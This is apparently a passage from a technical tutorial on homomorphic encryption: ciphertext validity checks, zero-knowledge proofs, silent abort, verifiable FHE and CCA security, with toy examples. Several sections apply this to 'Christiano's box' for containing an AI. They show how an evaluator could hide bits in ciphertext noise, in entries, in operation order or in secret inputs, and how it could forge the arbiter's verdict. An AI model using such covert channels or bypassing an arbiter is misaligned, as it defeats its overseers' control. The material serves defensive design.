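A ciphertext can be only partly checked for well-formedness. Someone without the secret key can check its format but can't tell whether its noise is small. The key holder can measure the noise. Anyone who encrypts data can prove that they did it properly, but an evaluator can't give that kind of proof for a result it computed. Refusing a bad ciphertext can also leak information, so the key holder must be careful how it responds when a check fails.

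### What a gatekeeper can see

A gatekeeper can reject a ciphertext that has the wrong number of entries or an entry outside the range from 0 to q − 1. It can also spot a few special cases, such as an all-zero vector a or an exact copy of an encrypted key bit, but the evaluator can disguise these by adding an encryption of zero.

A valid ciphertext also looks like a random one. The LWE assumption is that no efficient procedure can distinguish pairs of the form (a, ⟨a, s⟩ + e) from pairs (a, b) in which b is random. Between operations, FHEW stores bits in a tighter encoding than the one used so far. A 0 sits near phase 0 and a 1 near phase 128, out of 512, with noise between −31 and 31. Only 126 of the 512 phases are valid, so about three quarters of all random pairs are invalid. A check that could recognise the invalid pairs could therefore distinguish LWE pairs from random ones.

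A public noise test would even reveal the key. Anyone could raise b until a ciphertext failed, use that to work out its noise, and form the same exact equations as in the complaint-based attacks described earlier, so a secure scheme of this type can't have such a test.

Nuida (2022), in *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, calls ciphertexts publicly recognizable if anyone can tell valid ones from invalid ones, and privately recognizable if doing so requires the secret key. With the noise limit above, FHEW ciphertexts are only privately recognizable.

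### What the key holder can measure

The key holder computes the phase, subtracts the nearest encoded message, and rejects the ciphertext if the remainder is too large. This catches most random strings, as well as ciphertexts that an evaluator has pushed close to the border between two messages.

However, the evaluator can still choose among the noise values that pass. If there are R of them, the noise can carry up to log₂ R bits to someone who reads the phase. For FHEW's modulus of 512:

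| Noise allowed | Values R | Hidden bits, at most | Random ciphertexts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −31 to 31 | 63 | 5.98 | 25% |
| −15 to 15 | 31 | 4.95 | 12% |
| −7 to 7 | 15 | 3.91 | 6% |
| −3 to 3 | 7 | 2.81 | 3% |

Halving the noise limit removes only about one hidden bit for each bit of the answer, and the limit can't go below the noise that honest evaluation produces. With a limit of 31, a 1,000-bit answer could carry almost 6,000 hidden bits.

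The check also does very little to stop messages hidden in a. Using the overwriting trick described earlier to change only the lowest bit of each of the 500 entries typically moves the phase by about 13, so a ciphertext that started with little noise will usually still pass. Anyone watching the connection has also read those 500 bits before the key holder starts checking.

A ciphertext that encrypts the wrong answer can also pass a well-formedness check. For example, replacing (a, b) with (−a, 128 − b) turns an encryption of 0 into an encryption of 1 and vice versa, and the noise only changes sign.

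### A scheme with a built-in check

*On CCA-Secure Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Loftus, May and colleagues, presents a scheme whose decryption procedure rejects malformed ciphertexts. The scheme builds on Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren's variant of Gentry's original scheme. In that variant, the key holder recovers both the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it. The key holder can then encrypt the message again with the same random numbers and compare the result with the original ciphertext.

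The sender writes the message bits as the coefficients of a polynomial M(X), picks a polynomial R(X) with small random coefficients, and computes C(X) = M(X) + 2R(X). The public key contains two numbers, d and α, and the ciphertext is the single number C(α) modulo d.

A toy version uses polynomials with two coefficients, where X² = −1. The public key is d = 2,617 and α = −667, and the secret key is the polynomial G(X) = 51 + 4X. The keys match because G(α) = 51 − 2,668 = −2,617, which is 0 modulo d.

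1. To encrypt the bits 1 and 0, the sender picks R = 1 − X. This gives C = 3 − 2X, and the ciphertext is 3 + 2 × 667 = 1,337.
2. The key holder looks for a multiple of G close to 1,337 and finds (26 − 2X) · G = 1,334 + 2X. Subtracting it leaves 3 − 2X, whose coefficients are odd and even, so the bits are 1 and 0.
3. The key holder computes C(α) again, gets 1,337, and confirms that both coefficients lie between −3 and 3.

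If an attacker sends 1,400 instead, the same method leaves 15 − 6X, and the key holder rejects it. Only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 2,617 possible ciphertexts pass, or about 2%. With N coefficients, a random ciphertext passes with probability at most about 2^−N, which makes passing by chance practically impossible with real parameters. In FHEW, by contrast, a quarter of random ciphertexts pass the key holder's noise check.

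This gives the scheme a property called plaintext awareness. Anyone who produces an acceptable ciphertext must already know the message in it, so having it decrypted reveals nothing new. Together with IND-CPA security, plaintext awareness implies security against the lunchtime (CCA1) attacks described earlier. Loftus and colleagues attacked a related version that encrypts single bits and lacks the check. They recovered the key in seconds, halving the range of possible keys with roughly every decrypted bit.

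The proof needs a lattice knowledge assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here the multiples of G. Under this assumption, if a program can output a point very close to the grid, then a second program that sees the first one's random choices can find the nearby grid point. In other words, nobody can produce such a point without knowing the grid point near it. This is a much stronger kind of assumption than assuming that a particular problem is hard, because it concerns how every possible program works.

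The result is also limited to a somewhat homomorphic scheme, which runs only short computations, because bootstrapping would require publishing an encrypted key. Later work broke the mathematical problem behind the scheme, so the scheme is mainly of interest as a design.

The check also creates a weakness. Suppose an attacker intercepts the ciphertext 1,337 and can find out which ciphertexts the key holder accepts. The attacker submits 1,338, which corresponds to 4 − 2X, and the key holder rejects it. The first coefficient of the intercepted ciphertext must therefore be 3, which is odd, so the first bit is 1. Adding multiples of α reveals the second coefficient in the same way. The attack by Loftus and colleagues takes about N × log₂ T such queries to read a whole message, where T is the largest coefficient the check allows.

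As Fauzi and colleagues noted, most homomorphic schemes avoid this particular weakness because their decryption never rejects a ciphertext.

### Proving that a fresh encryption is well formed

A sender knows the random numbers it used for encryption, so it can prove to a gatekeeper that the ciphertext is well formed. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing those numbers or the message.

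Voting is a typical application. Each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1, and a server adds up the ciphertexts. A news item from the cryptographers' association IACR (2024) gives the example of a malicious voter who encrypts 145127835 instead and ruins the count. The sum is still a well-formed ciphertext, so the server has to detect the invalid vote before adding it.

For BFV, the sender proves that it knows polynomials u, e₀, e₁ and m that satisfy

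c₀ = pk₀ · u + e₀ + Δ · m (mod q)

c₁ = pk₁ · u + e₁ (mod q).

Here (c₀, c₁) is the ciphertext, (pk₀, pk₁) is the public key, and Δ is a fixed number that scales up the message. The coefficients of u must be −1, 0 or 1, those of e₀ and e₁ must lie between −B and B, and those of m must be in the permitted message range.

Without these size limits, the proof would not rule out any malformed ciphertext, because every pair of polynomials (c₀, c₁) satisfies the equations when u = m = 0, e₀ = c₀ and e₁ = c₁.

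Many proof systems handle only equations modulo a large prime, where "small" has no direct meaning, so the sender has to express smallness through equations. A coefficient x of u is −1, 0 or 1 exactly when x(x − 1)(x + 1) = 0. To show that a noise value e lies between −16 and 15, the sender can write e + 16 as a five-digit binary number and prove that each digit x satisfies x(x − 1) = 0. This takes six equations per noise value. A BFV ciphertext with 1,024 coefficients in each half has 2,048 noise values, which need about 12,000 equations in total.

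The sender also has to prove that the polynomial products are right. Comparing both sides of an equation at one random point is much quicker than multiplying everything out inside the proof. Two different polynomials of degree below 2,048 agree at no more than 2,047 points. If the random point comes from a set of 2²⁰⁰ numbers, a false equation passes this check with probability below 2⁻¹⁸⁹.

These proofs are fast enough for practical use. *Greco* (Bottazzi, 2024) describes a prover for ciphertexts of this kind and concludes that it could be used in user-facing applications without much inconvenience. The forum post *Proving BFV input-ciphertext validity in Noir/UltraHonk (ZKPoK for fhEVM-style inputs)*, by the developer of another library, reports about 0.9 seconds per proof for 1,024 coefficients. It also mentions that TFHE-rs already includes a proof system for its own ciphertexts, based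 on work by Benoît Libert.

Proof size depends on the method. *Short Discrete Log Proofs for FHE and Ring-LWE Ciphertexts* uses proofs based on discrete logarithms because lattice-based proofs, which seem the natural choice, are rather long. The discrete-log proofs take about 1 kilobyte for a ciphertext of NewHope, a related encryption scheme. Libert reduced the proof to three or six group elements, probably a few hundred bytes, but his method was slow for the sender.

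Researchers at Zama, the company behind TFHE-rs, have since made it faster. *Faster Short Pairing-Based NIZK Proofs for Ring LWE Ciphertexts* (Bernard, Elkazdadi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of exponentiations, the slowest step, by a factor of about seven, but makes the proofs slightly longer. It also shrinks the public file the proof system needs by a factor of about nine, to 1.5 megabytes.

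A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the sender's data is its own. Loftus and colleagues describe three parties who each encrypt a bit and learn only the majority. If the third party copies the first party's ciphertext, the majority always equals the first party's bit, so the third party learns that bit. The third party can disguise the copy by adding an encryption of zero. To prevent copying, Loftus and colleagues have each party encrypt its message under two keys and prove that it knows the common message. The proof must also be non-malleable, so that nobody can turn someone else's proof into one for a related ciphertext. The server checks the proof and computes on one of the two ciphertexts.

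Some of the TFHE guarantees in the previous section hold for every choice of encryption randomness, but only if the ciphertext came from encrypting a message. A proof of this kind lets a gatekeeper verify that condition. It doesn't stop a sender from choosing the randomness so that the ciphertext carries a hidden message.

### Why the evaluator can't prove the same thing

An honest evaluator doesn't know the message or the noise in its output, so it can't prove anything about them directly. Computed results also often lack the form of a fresh encryption. If the evaluator adds 100 fresh BFV ciphertexts, their random polynomials u add up too, and the sum usually has coefficients outside the range from −1 to 1 that fresh encryption uses.

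A dishonest evaluator can ignore the encrypted data, encrypt an answer of its own choice with the public key, and give a valid proof that the ciphertext is well formed. In Christiano's box, it could return an encrypted 1 as the arbiter's verdict, together with such a proof. A proof of fresh encryption would be a bad sign here, because it would show that the evaluator knows the verdict, which it should not. The evaluator needs to prove instead that it carried out the agreed steps on the agreed inputs.

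### What to do with an invalid ciphertext

A key holder that finds an invalid ciphertext can return an error, substitute a default value, or accept whatever message the phase rounds to. The choice matters when a server sends ciphertexts back to the client for re-encryption.

Nuida shows that rejecting a malformed ciphertext can reveal the client's data. Suppose the server takes an encrypted bit and adds 128 to b. If the bit was 0, the phase is now near 128, so the client sees a valid encryption of 1. If the bit was 1, the phase is near 256, which matches no valid message, so the client rejects the ciphertext and the server learns the bit.

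| Client's policy | Reply if the bit was 0 | Reply if the bit was 1 | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an error | encryption of 1 | error | the bit |
| Substitute 0 | encryption of 1 | encryption of 0 | nothing |
| Round to the nearest message | encryption of 1 | encryption of 1 | nothing |

With the first policy, the server learns the bit from a single query, even if the client then ends the session permanently. That bit may be all an attacker needs, for example if it records a diagnosis. With the last two policies, the server always gets a ciphertext that it can't read.

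Nuida recommends the second policy and calls it silent abort. He proves that it protects the client if the scheme is IND-CPA secure, has a sanitization algorithm, and remains secure when encryptions of its key bits are published. As in the earlier proof for sanitized schemes, the server could have produced the reply itself by encrypting each digit of its own ciphertext, using the encrypted key to run the validity check and decryption homomorphically, and sanitizing the result.

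Nuida presented the attack as a gap in earlier work by Akavia and Vald, which used funcCPA security to protect such services. Akavia and colleagues reply that Nuida changed the definition while keeping its name, and that the attack doesn't affect their result. Under their definition, the attacker's game must treat invalid ciphertexts exactly as the real client does. If the client returns errors, the game does too, so a scheme vulnerable to Nuida's attack isn't funcCPA-secure.

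Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they disagree mostly about what counts as a ciphertext. Nuida counts only FHEW pairs with small noise. Akavia and colleagues count every pair that decrypts to some message, and their theorem about sanitized schemes requires every ciphertext to decrypt to a message. A developer who reads only that sanitization gives funcCPA security could easily break the guarantee by adding a noise check that returns errors, so Nuida's warning is useful even if the original theorem was correct.

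Silent abort works only if the server sees only ciphertexts. If a hospital decrypts a final answer, gets the default value and asks for a rerun, the server learns as much as it would from an error. The hospital also shouldn't mistake a default 0 for a real test result. It is better off recording the failure privately and behaving toward the server as if the computation had succeeded. For a box, the obvious default is to treat an invalid verdict as a no.

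### Making the output useless instead

Conditional disclosure lets a party release a secret only if an encrypted value meets some condition, without learning whether it does. For example, suppose a company has a ciphertext that should encrypt x = 1, and it wants to release the number 42 only in that case. It picks a random r and computes, under encryption,

42 + r · (x − 1) (mod 101).

If x is 1, the result is 42. If x is 5, the result is 42 + 4r, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 and so contains no information about 42.

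The malicious circuit privacy construction of Ostrovsky and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same principle to make its output useless when the client's key or ciphertext is malformed. Döttling and Dujmovic note that zero-knowledge proofs could also enforce well-formedness, but these proofs, unlike conditional disclosure, would need a common reference string (public data that both parties trust).

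A gatekeeper with honestly made keys can use the computation from Nuida's proof to apply the key holder's check without having the secret key. It encrypts the digits of the evaluator's ciphertext, measures the noise under encryption, and produces an encryption of the message if the noise is within the limit and an encryption of 0 otherwise. Because this check works with exact digits, the evaluator can't exploit the rounding errors that affect an ordinary refresh. It probably takes considerably more computation, though.

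### A key that opens only legitimate outputs

In 2010, Christiano proposed a restricted key that would keep a curious experimenter from reading a rejected answer. No existing scheme provided one, but he was confident that capable people could work it out.

We can think of a restricted key as a program that contains the real key, tests a ciphertext and decrypts it only if the test succeeds. But the experimenter has the program and could extract the key from it. Hiding the key inside the program requires something like indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far from practical. The test would also need to check more than the noise, because a rejected answer can be a valid ciphertext.

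A trusted gatekeeper could achieve something similar with ordinary FHE and two keys. The AI runs under the first key, which the experimenter destroys after setup. The gatekeeper holds a copy of the first key encrypted under the second, and uses it to run the arbiter's test on the answer and convert the result to the second key. The experimenter, who has only the second key, receives the answer if it passes and zeros if it fails. A rejected answer stays encrypted under the first key. The gatekeeper must never hand over its encrypted copy of that key, because the experimenter could decrypt it and then read everything.

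## How can an evaluator prove that it ran the agreed computation?

The evaluator can attach a succinct proof, a short string that lets the key holder or a gatekeeper confirm a long computation without repeating it. Some of these proofs guarantee only that the output decrypts to the right answer, while others guarantee that the output is exactly the ciphertext the agreed algorithm produces, so the evaluator cannot hide a message in it. Both kinds are hard to produce for FHE, and both are much less useful if the evaluator can add secret inputs.

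### What verifiable FHE guarantees

Viand and colleagues define a verifiable FHE scheme as five algorithms:

- KGen(f) makes the keys for an agreed function f.
- Enc(x) encrypts the input x as a ciphertext c_x and adds a tag τ_x, which the key holder needs later for checking.
- Eval(c_x) returns an output ciphertext c_y and some evidence τ_y.
- Verify(c_y, τ_x, τ_y) accepts or rejects the output.
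- Dec(c_y) decrypts it.

In their main construction, the tag is just a copy of c_x and the evidence is a succinct proof.

The scheme has to meet four conditions. Correctness means that an honest output decrypts to f(x), and completeness means that Verify always accepts an honest output. Soundness means that an efficient attacker has at most a negligible chance of producing c_y and τ_y that Verify accepts even though Dec(c_y) ≠ f(x). Security is defined by the earlier IND-CCA1 game, except that the decryption oracle runs Verify first and decrypts only ciphertexts that pass.

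The attacker can also use this decryption oracle in the soundness game. Under earlier definitions, it learned only whether a proof had passed. Viand and colleagues consider those definitions inconsistent, because they assume a server that cheats in the computation but ignores what it could learn from the client's reactions.

Verify may use the secret key, which suits a hospital checking its own results. A gatekeeper has no secret key, so it needs a proof that anyone can check. The definition adapts easily to public checking, but some of the constructions below don't.

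### One gate, two guarantees

Soundness concerns only what c_y decrypts to. This is plaintext correctness, and a great many ciphertexts satisfy it.

Suppose the hospital asks for the sum of the toy ciphertexts ((13, 40), 24) and ((5, 20), 55), as in the earlier example. Honest evaluation returns ((18, 60), 15), which decrypts to 0. Here is that output with three alternatives:

| Output | Decrypts to | Plaintext correctness | Exact evaluation |
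|---|---|---|---|
| ((18, 60), 15) | 0 | holds | holds |
| ((18, 60), 14) | 0 | holds | fails |
| ((0, 0), 0) | 0 | holds | fails |
| ((18, 60), 47) | 1 | fails | fails |

The toy scheme has 64³ = 262,144 possible ciphertexts, of which 135,168 decrypt to 0. Plaintext correctness permits any of those 135,168, so the evaluator has about 17 bits of choice. If it has agreed with an accomplice that an even b means yes, it can return the second row with a valid proof. For a one-bit FHEW ciphertext, the evaluator has about 4,508 bits of choice. Exact evaluation permits only the first row, so the evaluator can't choose the vector a or the noise.

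Walter, in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?*, writes the exact statement as

c = Eval(p, f, c₁, …, c_ℓ),

where p is the evaluation key and c₁, …, c_ℓ are the input ciphertexts. It pins down c only if Eval is deterministic. Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, note that this is the case for BFV, BGV, TFHE and CKKS. If the evaluator also draws random numbers, for example to flood the noise, the proof shows only that some random numbers lead to c, and the evaluator can pick ones that suit it.

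Besides the function, the two sides also have to agree on every gate, the position of every refresh, and the evaluation key. For example, an evaluator can multiply three encrypted numbers as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃). The answers are the same but the ciphertexts generally aren't, so an evaluator that is free to choose the order can hide one bit in that choice.

Even if the evaluator runs the agreed computation exactly, noise in the result can grow large enough to change the message. Viand and colleagues therefore limit their construction to functions that give a valid result for every permitted input. A proof of exact evaluation then implies that the plaintext result is correct, which is more than their definition of soundness requires.

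### Turning a multiplication into equations

A BGV ciphertext (c₀, c₁) decrypts through c₀ + c₁ · s, where s is the secret key and everything is a polynomial. To multiply it by (d₀, d₁), the evaluator expands the product of the two decryption formulas:

(c₀ + c₁s)(d₀ + d₁s) = c₀d₀ + (c₀d₁ + c₁d₀)s + c₁d₁s².

This gives a ciphertext with three parts. The relinearization key, which encrypts s², brings it back to two. The evaluator splits the third part into small digits, multiplies each digit by the matching piece of the key, and adds the results to the first two parts. It usually finishes by switching to a smaller modulus to reduce the noise.

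A succinct proof of all this takes four steps.

1. The evaluator records every intermediate value: the products, the digits, the rounded results and the output.
2. It expresses each operation as equations between recorded values. Many proof systems use a format called R1CS, in which each equation says that one sum multiplied by another equals a third.
3. It commits to the record by sending a short fingerprint, after which it can't change any entry.
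4. The verifier sends random challenges, and the evaluator answers with a few values computed from the record, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint.

For a small example, take polynomials with two coefficients modulo 17, where X² = −1. Let c₀ = 3 + 2X and d₀ = 5 + X. Their ordinary product is 15 + 13X + 2X², and replacing X² with −1 gives 13 + 13X. The evaluator records this product together with the number 2, because

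(3 + 2X)(5 + X) = (13 + 13X) + 2(X² + 1).

The verifier picks X = 3. The left side is 9 × 8 = 72, or 4 modulo 17. The right side is 52 + 20 = 72, so the check passes. If the evaluator had recorded 14 + 13X instead, the right side would be 73, or 5 modulo 17, and the check would fail. In real proof systems, like the ones for fresh encryptions, the verifier picks X from a far larger set, so a false equation almost never passes.

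Step 3 must come before step 4. An evaluator that knew X would be 3 could record 14 + 13X and replace the 2 with a 7. The right side would then be 53 + 70 = 123, which is 4 modulo 17, and the false product would pass.

The verifier can test all the equations at once by multiplying the error in each by a random weight and checking that the total is zero. If even one equation is false, the total is very unlikely to be zero. The verifier also doesn't have to be online. The evaluator can derive the challenges by hashing its own fingerprint, since it can't predict the hash before the record is complete.

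The equations must allow only one way of splitting each number into digits. In base 4, the number 3 is the digit 3, but if the equations also allowed −1 as a digit, the evaluator could write 3 as 4 − 1. Both versions lead to a correct encryption of the same message, but the ciphertexts differ, so the evaluator could hide a bit in every ambiguous digit.

### Proving a refresh

A TFHE refresh starts by rounding the ciphertext to a smaller modulus and then rotates a lookup table. Switching the toy ciphertext ((13, 40), 24) from modulus 64 to modulus 16 gives ((3, 10), 6). To prove the first rounding, the evaluator shows that 13 = 4 × 3 + 1 and that the remainder lies between −2 and 1. Without limits on the remainder, the evaluator could claim that 13/4 rounds to any integer.

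Next, the evaluator rotates the table back by 6 places and calls the result T₀. If K₁ is the encrypted first key bit, the next state is

T₁ = T₀ + K₁ ⊡ (X³ · T₀ − T₀).

The symbol ⊡ means multiplication by an encrypted bit. T₁ encrypts the same table as T₀ if the key bit is 0, and that table rotated by 3 if the bit is 1. The second key bit controls a rotation by 10 in the same way, and the evaluator then extracts the answer from the final table. Each ⊡ involves splitting numbers into digits and multiplying polynomials, so it needs the same kinds of equations as the BGV multiplication. The proof only relates ciphertexts to one another, so it doesn't require the value of any key bit.

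A real refresh has 600 to 700 of these rotations. Zama's *Verifiable FHE Bootstrapping using SNARKs* describes a first attempt to put them all into one set of equations. The attempt ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes, even with moderate toy parameters.

The solution was to prove one rotation at a time. Each proof covers the current rotation and the verification of the previous proof, so checking the last proof is enough to check the whole chain. The equations are the same at every step, and a counter determines whether the step is a plain rotation, a rotation controlled by a key bit, or the key switch that converts the result back to the original key. This reduced the memory requirement to what an ordinary laptop has.

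Zama also had to change TFHE. It replaced the ciphertext modulus with the prime used by its proof software, plonky2, and rebuilt the key switch using the ⊡ operation. It adjusted the parameters to keep the scheme correct, still aiming for 128-bit security. The proof therefore applies to a variant of TFHE, and a hospital that wants exact evaluation has to use that variant too. The post left open how to extend the proof from one refresh to an entire program.

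### Why FHE is awkward to prove

Most proof systems do arithmetic modulo one large prime, typically of 254 bits. BGV instead works with polynomials that usually have more than 8,192 coefficients, each taken modulo a number q chosen for the application.

The polynomials are the easier part. FHE software already multiplies two polynomials by using a fast transform that reduces the work to separate multiplications of numbers, and a proof can use the transformed values directly.

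The modulus q is harder to match. Setting it equal to the proof system's prime adds unnecessary work to small computations, because a larger q weakens FHE unless the polynomials also get longer. A large computation may need a q bigger than that prime. BGV also switches to a smaller modulus partway through, so no single prime could match every modulus it uses.

Alternatively, the evaluator can imitate arithmetic modulo q inside the larger field. Suppose q = 64 and the proof system works modulo 10,007. To prove that 13 × 40 is 8 modulo 64, the evaluator shows that

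520 = 64 × 8 + 8,

with both the multiplier and the remainder between 0 and 63. The size limits are the expensive part, but the proof is worthless without them. Modulo 10,007, the evaluator could claim a remainder of 9 and use 6,106 as the multiplier, because 64 × 6,106 + 9 = 390,793, which is 520 modulo 10,007.

Viand and colleagues save work by reducing modulo q less often. If q has 60 bits and the prime has 254, about four multiplications fit before the numbers can overflow, so the evaluator needs a quarter as many reductions. Splitting q into two 30-bit parts halves the work again.

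Rounding and digit splitting cause similar trouble, since each needs several equations to express an operation that a processor does in one instruction. Viand and colleagues chose BGV partly because it needs the fewest operations of this kind. They avoided FHEW and TFHE because efficient software for those schemes relies on floating-point arithmetic, which takes a lot of computation to prove.

The proof also has to show that the evaluator used the genuine evaluation key, which may take up gigabytes. A verifier that had to read the whole key for every proof would save little work. Some proof systems let the verifier process the program and other fixed data once and keep a short summary. Walter points out that this preparation takes about as much work as the computation itself, so it is worthwhile only if the client runs the same function many times. The server could instead do the preparation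 and publish the result somewhere a competitor might check it, such as a blockchain.

General-purpose proof systems are still an option. *vFHE* (Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues, 2024) calls zero-knowledge succinct proofs the most flexible and promising way to protect FHE computations. It provides two frameworks, circomlib-FHE and zkOpenFHE, for adding such proofs to existing FHE programs.

### Proof systems adapted to FHE

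Rinocchio, a system by Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez, works directly with the polynomials that FHE uses. Its equations can multiply two polynomials in one step without imitating the modulus. But it handles only addition and multiplication, not the rounding that relinearization and modulus switching often involve. Its random challenges also come from a smaller set, so for typical FHE parameters a false proof could pass with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰. Viand and colleagues run it three times to make that probability negligible.

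*Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Efficient Public Verification* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends R1CS to polynomials and covers the awkward steps of FHEW, digit splitting and modulus switching. The proofs' security rests on standard lattice problems, much as FHE's does. Anyone can check the proofs, so this design suits a gatekeeper well. Its main drawback is the prover's work, which can grow with the square of the program's size.

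Homomorphic hashing shrinks the ciphertexts before the evaluator proves anything about them. Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval used it in the first succinct proof system for FHE. The check at X = 3 in the example above illustrates the idea by turning the polynomials 3 + 2X and 5 + X into 9 and 8, whose product matched the value of the product polynomial at X = 3. A proof about a few such numbers can thus replace a proof about thousands of coefficients. This doesn't work with rounding, because the hash of a rounded polynomial can't be computed from the hash of the original. Viand and colleagues report that the method is therefore limited to simple schemes such as BV.

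All these systems prove statements about ciphertexts. The evaluator can instead prove that it computed f(x) correctly on the underlying messages, a statement that involves no FHE polynomials or rounding. It can't see those messages, so it has to produce the proof under encryption, and the key holder then decrypts and checks it. Walter lists succinct-proof constructions and names HELIOPOLIS as the exception that takes this approach.

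*Laminate* (Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets an evaluator prove that it ran the agreed computation under BGV or BFV. Committing to all the intermediate values would be very slow under encryption, so *Laminate* uses a proof system called GKR, which works backwards through the computation layer by layer and avoids those commitments. It also keeps one of the main advantages of BGV and BFV, that one operation can act on thousands of encrypted numbers at once.

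A proof about messages shows that the plaintext is correct but leaves the evaluator free to choose the noise and the vector a. Only the key holder can check it, so a gatekeeper can't use it. The key holder also has to decrypt the proof before knowing whether to trust it, so its reaction can again leak information about the key. If it complains about failed proofs, the evaluator can alter the ciphertexts of an honest proof and use the complaints to recover the key, as in the attacks described earlier. With a publicly checkable proof of exact evaluation, the evaluator can run the check itself, so it learns nothing new from a rejection.

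| Construction | What the proof covers | Fixes the output ciphertext? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viand and colleagues, without secret inputs | BGV evaluation | yes | the key holder, or anyone with a suitable proof system |
| Zama | one refresh in modified TFHE | yes | anyone |
| Huang and colleagues | FHEW evaluation | yes, if each number splits into digits in only one way | anyone |
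| Peshawaria and colleagues | the computation on the messages | no | the key holder |

The homomorphic authentication codes covered later belong in the same category as the last row when they protect the message and not the ciphertext.

Proof systems can also contain mistakes. In May 2026, Peshawaria and colleagues disclosed that earlier versions of their paper had a flaw in the step that packs the proof into fewer ciphertexts. They described an attack that exploits the flaw, and they fixed it with an extra randomized test, which makes the proofs longer.

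### When the evaluator has secret inputs

So far, the key holder has supplied all the data. But many services combine the client's data with secret data held by the server, such as a trained model. The function then has the form f(x, w), where x is the client's data and w is the server's, and the proof shows that some w leads to the output.

Viand and colleagues give an example that is common in machine learning:

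f(x, w₁, w₂) = x · w₁ + w₂.

If the server sets w₁ = 0, the output is w₂ regardless of what the client sent, and the server can still truthfully prove that it evaluated f. Soundness no longer rules out any answer, because for every y there is a w with f(x, w) = y.

If the server is allowed to supply w₂ as a ciphertext, it can choose ((32, 0), 0), which decrypts to the lowest digit of the first key entry. The earlier key-recovery attacks then still work, except that each malicious ciphertext now comes with a valid proof.

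The server can attack with ordinary numbers too. Suppose it multiplies the toy ciphertext ((13, 40), 24), which encrypts 1 with noise 3, by an odd number w₁ and sets w₂ = 0. The message should stay 1, but the noise grows by a factor of w₁:

- With w₁ = 5, the output is ((1, 8), 56). Its noise is 15, and it decrypts correctly.
- With w₁ = 7, the output is ((27, 24), 40). Its noise is 21, and it decrypts to 0.

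If the client complains about the second result but not the first, the server learns that the original noise was 3 or −3. This nearly gives the server one of the exact equations that the noise is meant to hide.

Viand and colleagues respond by adding an input predicate, a condition that w must meet. The server proves both that it evaluated f on w and that w satisfies the condition. In the toy example, the condition could be that w₁ lies between −5 and 5 and that w₂ is an unencrypted bit. If fresh ciphertexts have noise of at most 3, the output has noise of at most 15 and decrypts correctly for every permitted input. The client could instead build the condition into f, but the server would then have to check it under encryption, which is slower.

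A size limit still allows w₁ = 0. A server that holds a database could likewise delete an entry, such as an unwelcome Wikipedia article, and prove that it searched the rest correctly. A stricter predicate can prevent the server from changing its input between queries. The server commits to its model, the client tests it on questions with known answers, and every later proof must show that the server used the same model. This doesn't prove that the model is good, but the server can't swap in a worse one after the test. *Systematic Review on Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption (2026)* lists checking that inputs are correct as an open challenge, alongside checking the computation.

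The server can also use secret inputs to hide messages. In the toy example, w₁ could be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. All six give the same answer when w₂ = 0 but produce different ciphertexts, so the server can hide about 2.6 bits in the choice. It can't do this if it has to commit to w₁ before the data arrives. The server may also want to hide its model from the client. In the construction by Viand and colleagues, it does so by adding random encryptions of zero to the result. The choice of those encryptions is also a secret input, and the server can use it to signal even if its size is limited.

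Christiano's box needs none of this. The experimenter encrypts Hal's code and data, and the interpreter and arbiter are public programs. A proof of exact evaluation would therefore stop the evaluator from skipping the arbiter and encrypting its own favourable verdict.

### From proofs to chosen-ciphertext security

The construction by Viand and colleagues does not meet IND-CCA1, although they claimed it does. Mark Manulis and Jérôme Nguyen found that an attacker can cheat before the computation starts. The attacker presents ((32, 0), 0) as an input, applies the function that leaves its input unchanged, and attaches a valid proof. The decryption oracle accepts the proof and reveals a digit of the key. The attack also works if the input is an encrypted key bit from the evaluation key.

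Manulis and Nguyen (2024), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, close this gap by checking the inputs as well. Their conference slides, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), set out the construction:

1. The sender wraps each fresh ciphertext so that nobody can alter it, which gives IND-CCA2 security until someone evaluates it. If sender and receiver share a secret key, an authentication code or a signature is enough. With a public key, the sender can use the double encryption and proof described earlier.
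2. The key holder publishes the encrypted secret key for refresh without a wrapper. The evaluator can use it to refresh ciphertexts but can't pass it off as an input.
3. The evaluator proves that it ran the evaluation algorithm and that its inputs came from validly wrapped ciphertexts.

The second step avoids the lunchtime attack that seemed to rule out IND-CCA1 security for any scheme with a published bootstrapping key. According to Manulis and Nguyen, theirs is the first bootstrapping-based scheme to achieve IND-CCA1 security.

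It also meets a stronger notion called security against verified chosen-ciphertext attack (vCCA). The attacker can still request decryptions after receiving the challenge. For each request, an extraction procedure recovers the attacker's inputs from the proof, and the decryption oracle refuses if the challenge is among them. This blocks the trick of adding 32 to b, which defeats IND-CCA2 for every homomorphic scheme, while still allowing honest computation on encrypted data.

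For this extra security, the evaluator has to prove that the wrappers are valid as well as proving the evaluation. The proof system must also let the extraction procedure recover the inputs under demanding conditions, which Walter says most practical systems don't satisfy. Walter also notes that decryption in this scheme confirms only that the evaluator computed some permitted function. An evaluator could control the answer by choosing the function, so a gatekeeper would have to check the function as well.

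In Walter's alternative, the client checks the proof against its own record of the inputs it encrypted and the function it requested. Malformed inputs therefore fail the check immediately. Walter calls the resulting guarantee semi-active security, or IND-SA. In the security game, the attacker may submit any ciphertext for decryption but must state which function and which of the client's ciphertexts it came from. The oracle refuses to decrypt if the claimed result would directly reveal which challenge message was encrypted.

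If a ciphertext passes verification, soundness means that it is the exact output of Eval, and correctness means that it decrypts to f(x). The attacker could have computed f(x) itself, so the decryption gives it no new information. An ordinary IND-CPA secure scheme and a sound proof system are therefore enough for this notion of security, and Huang and colleagues show that their scheme meets it.

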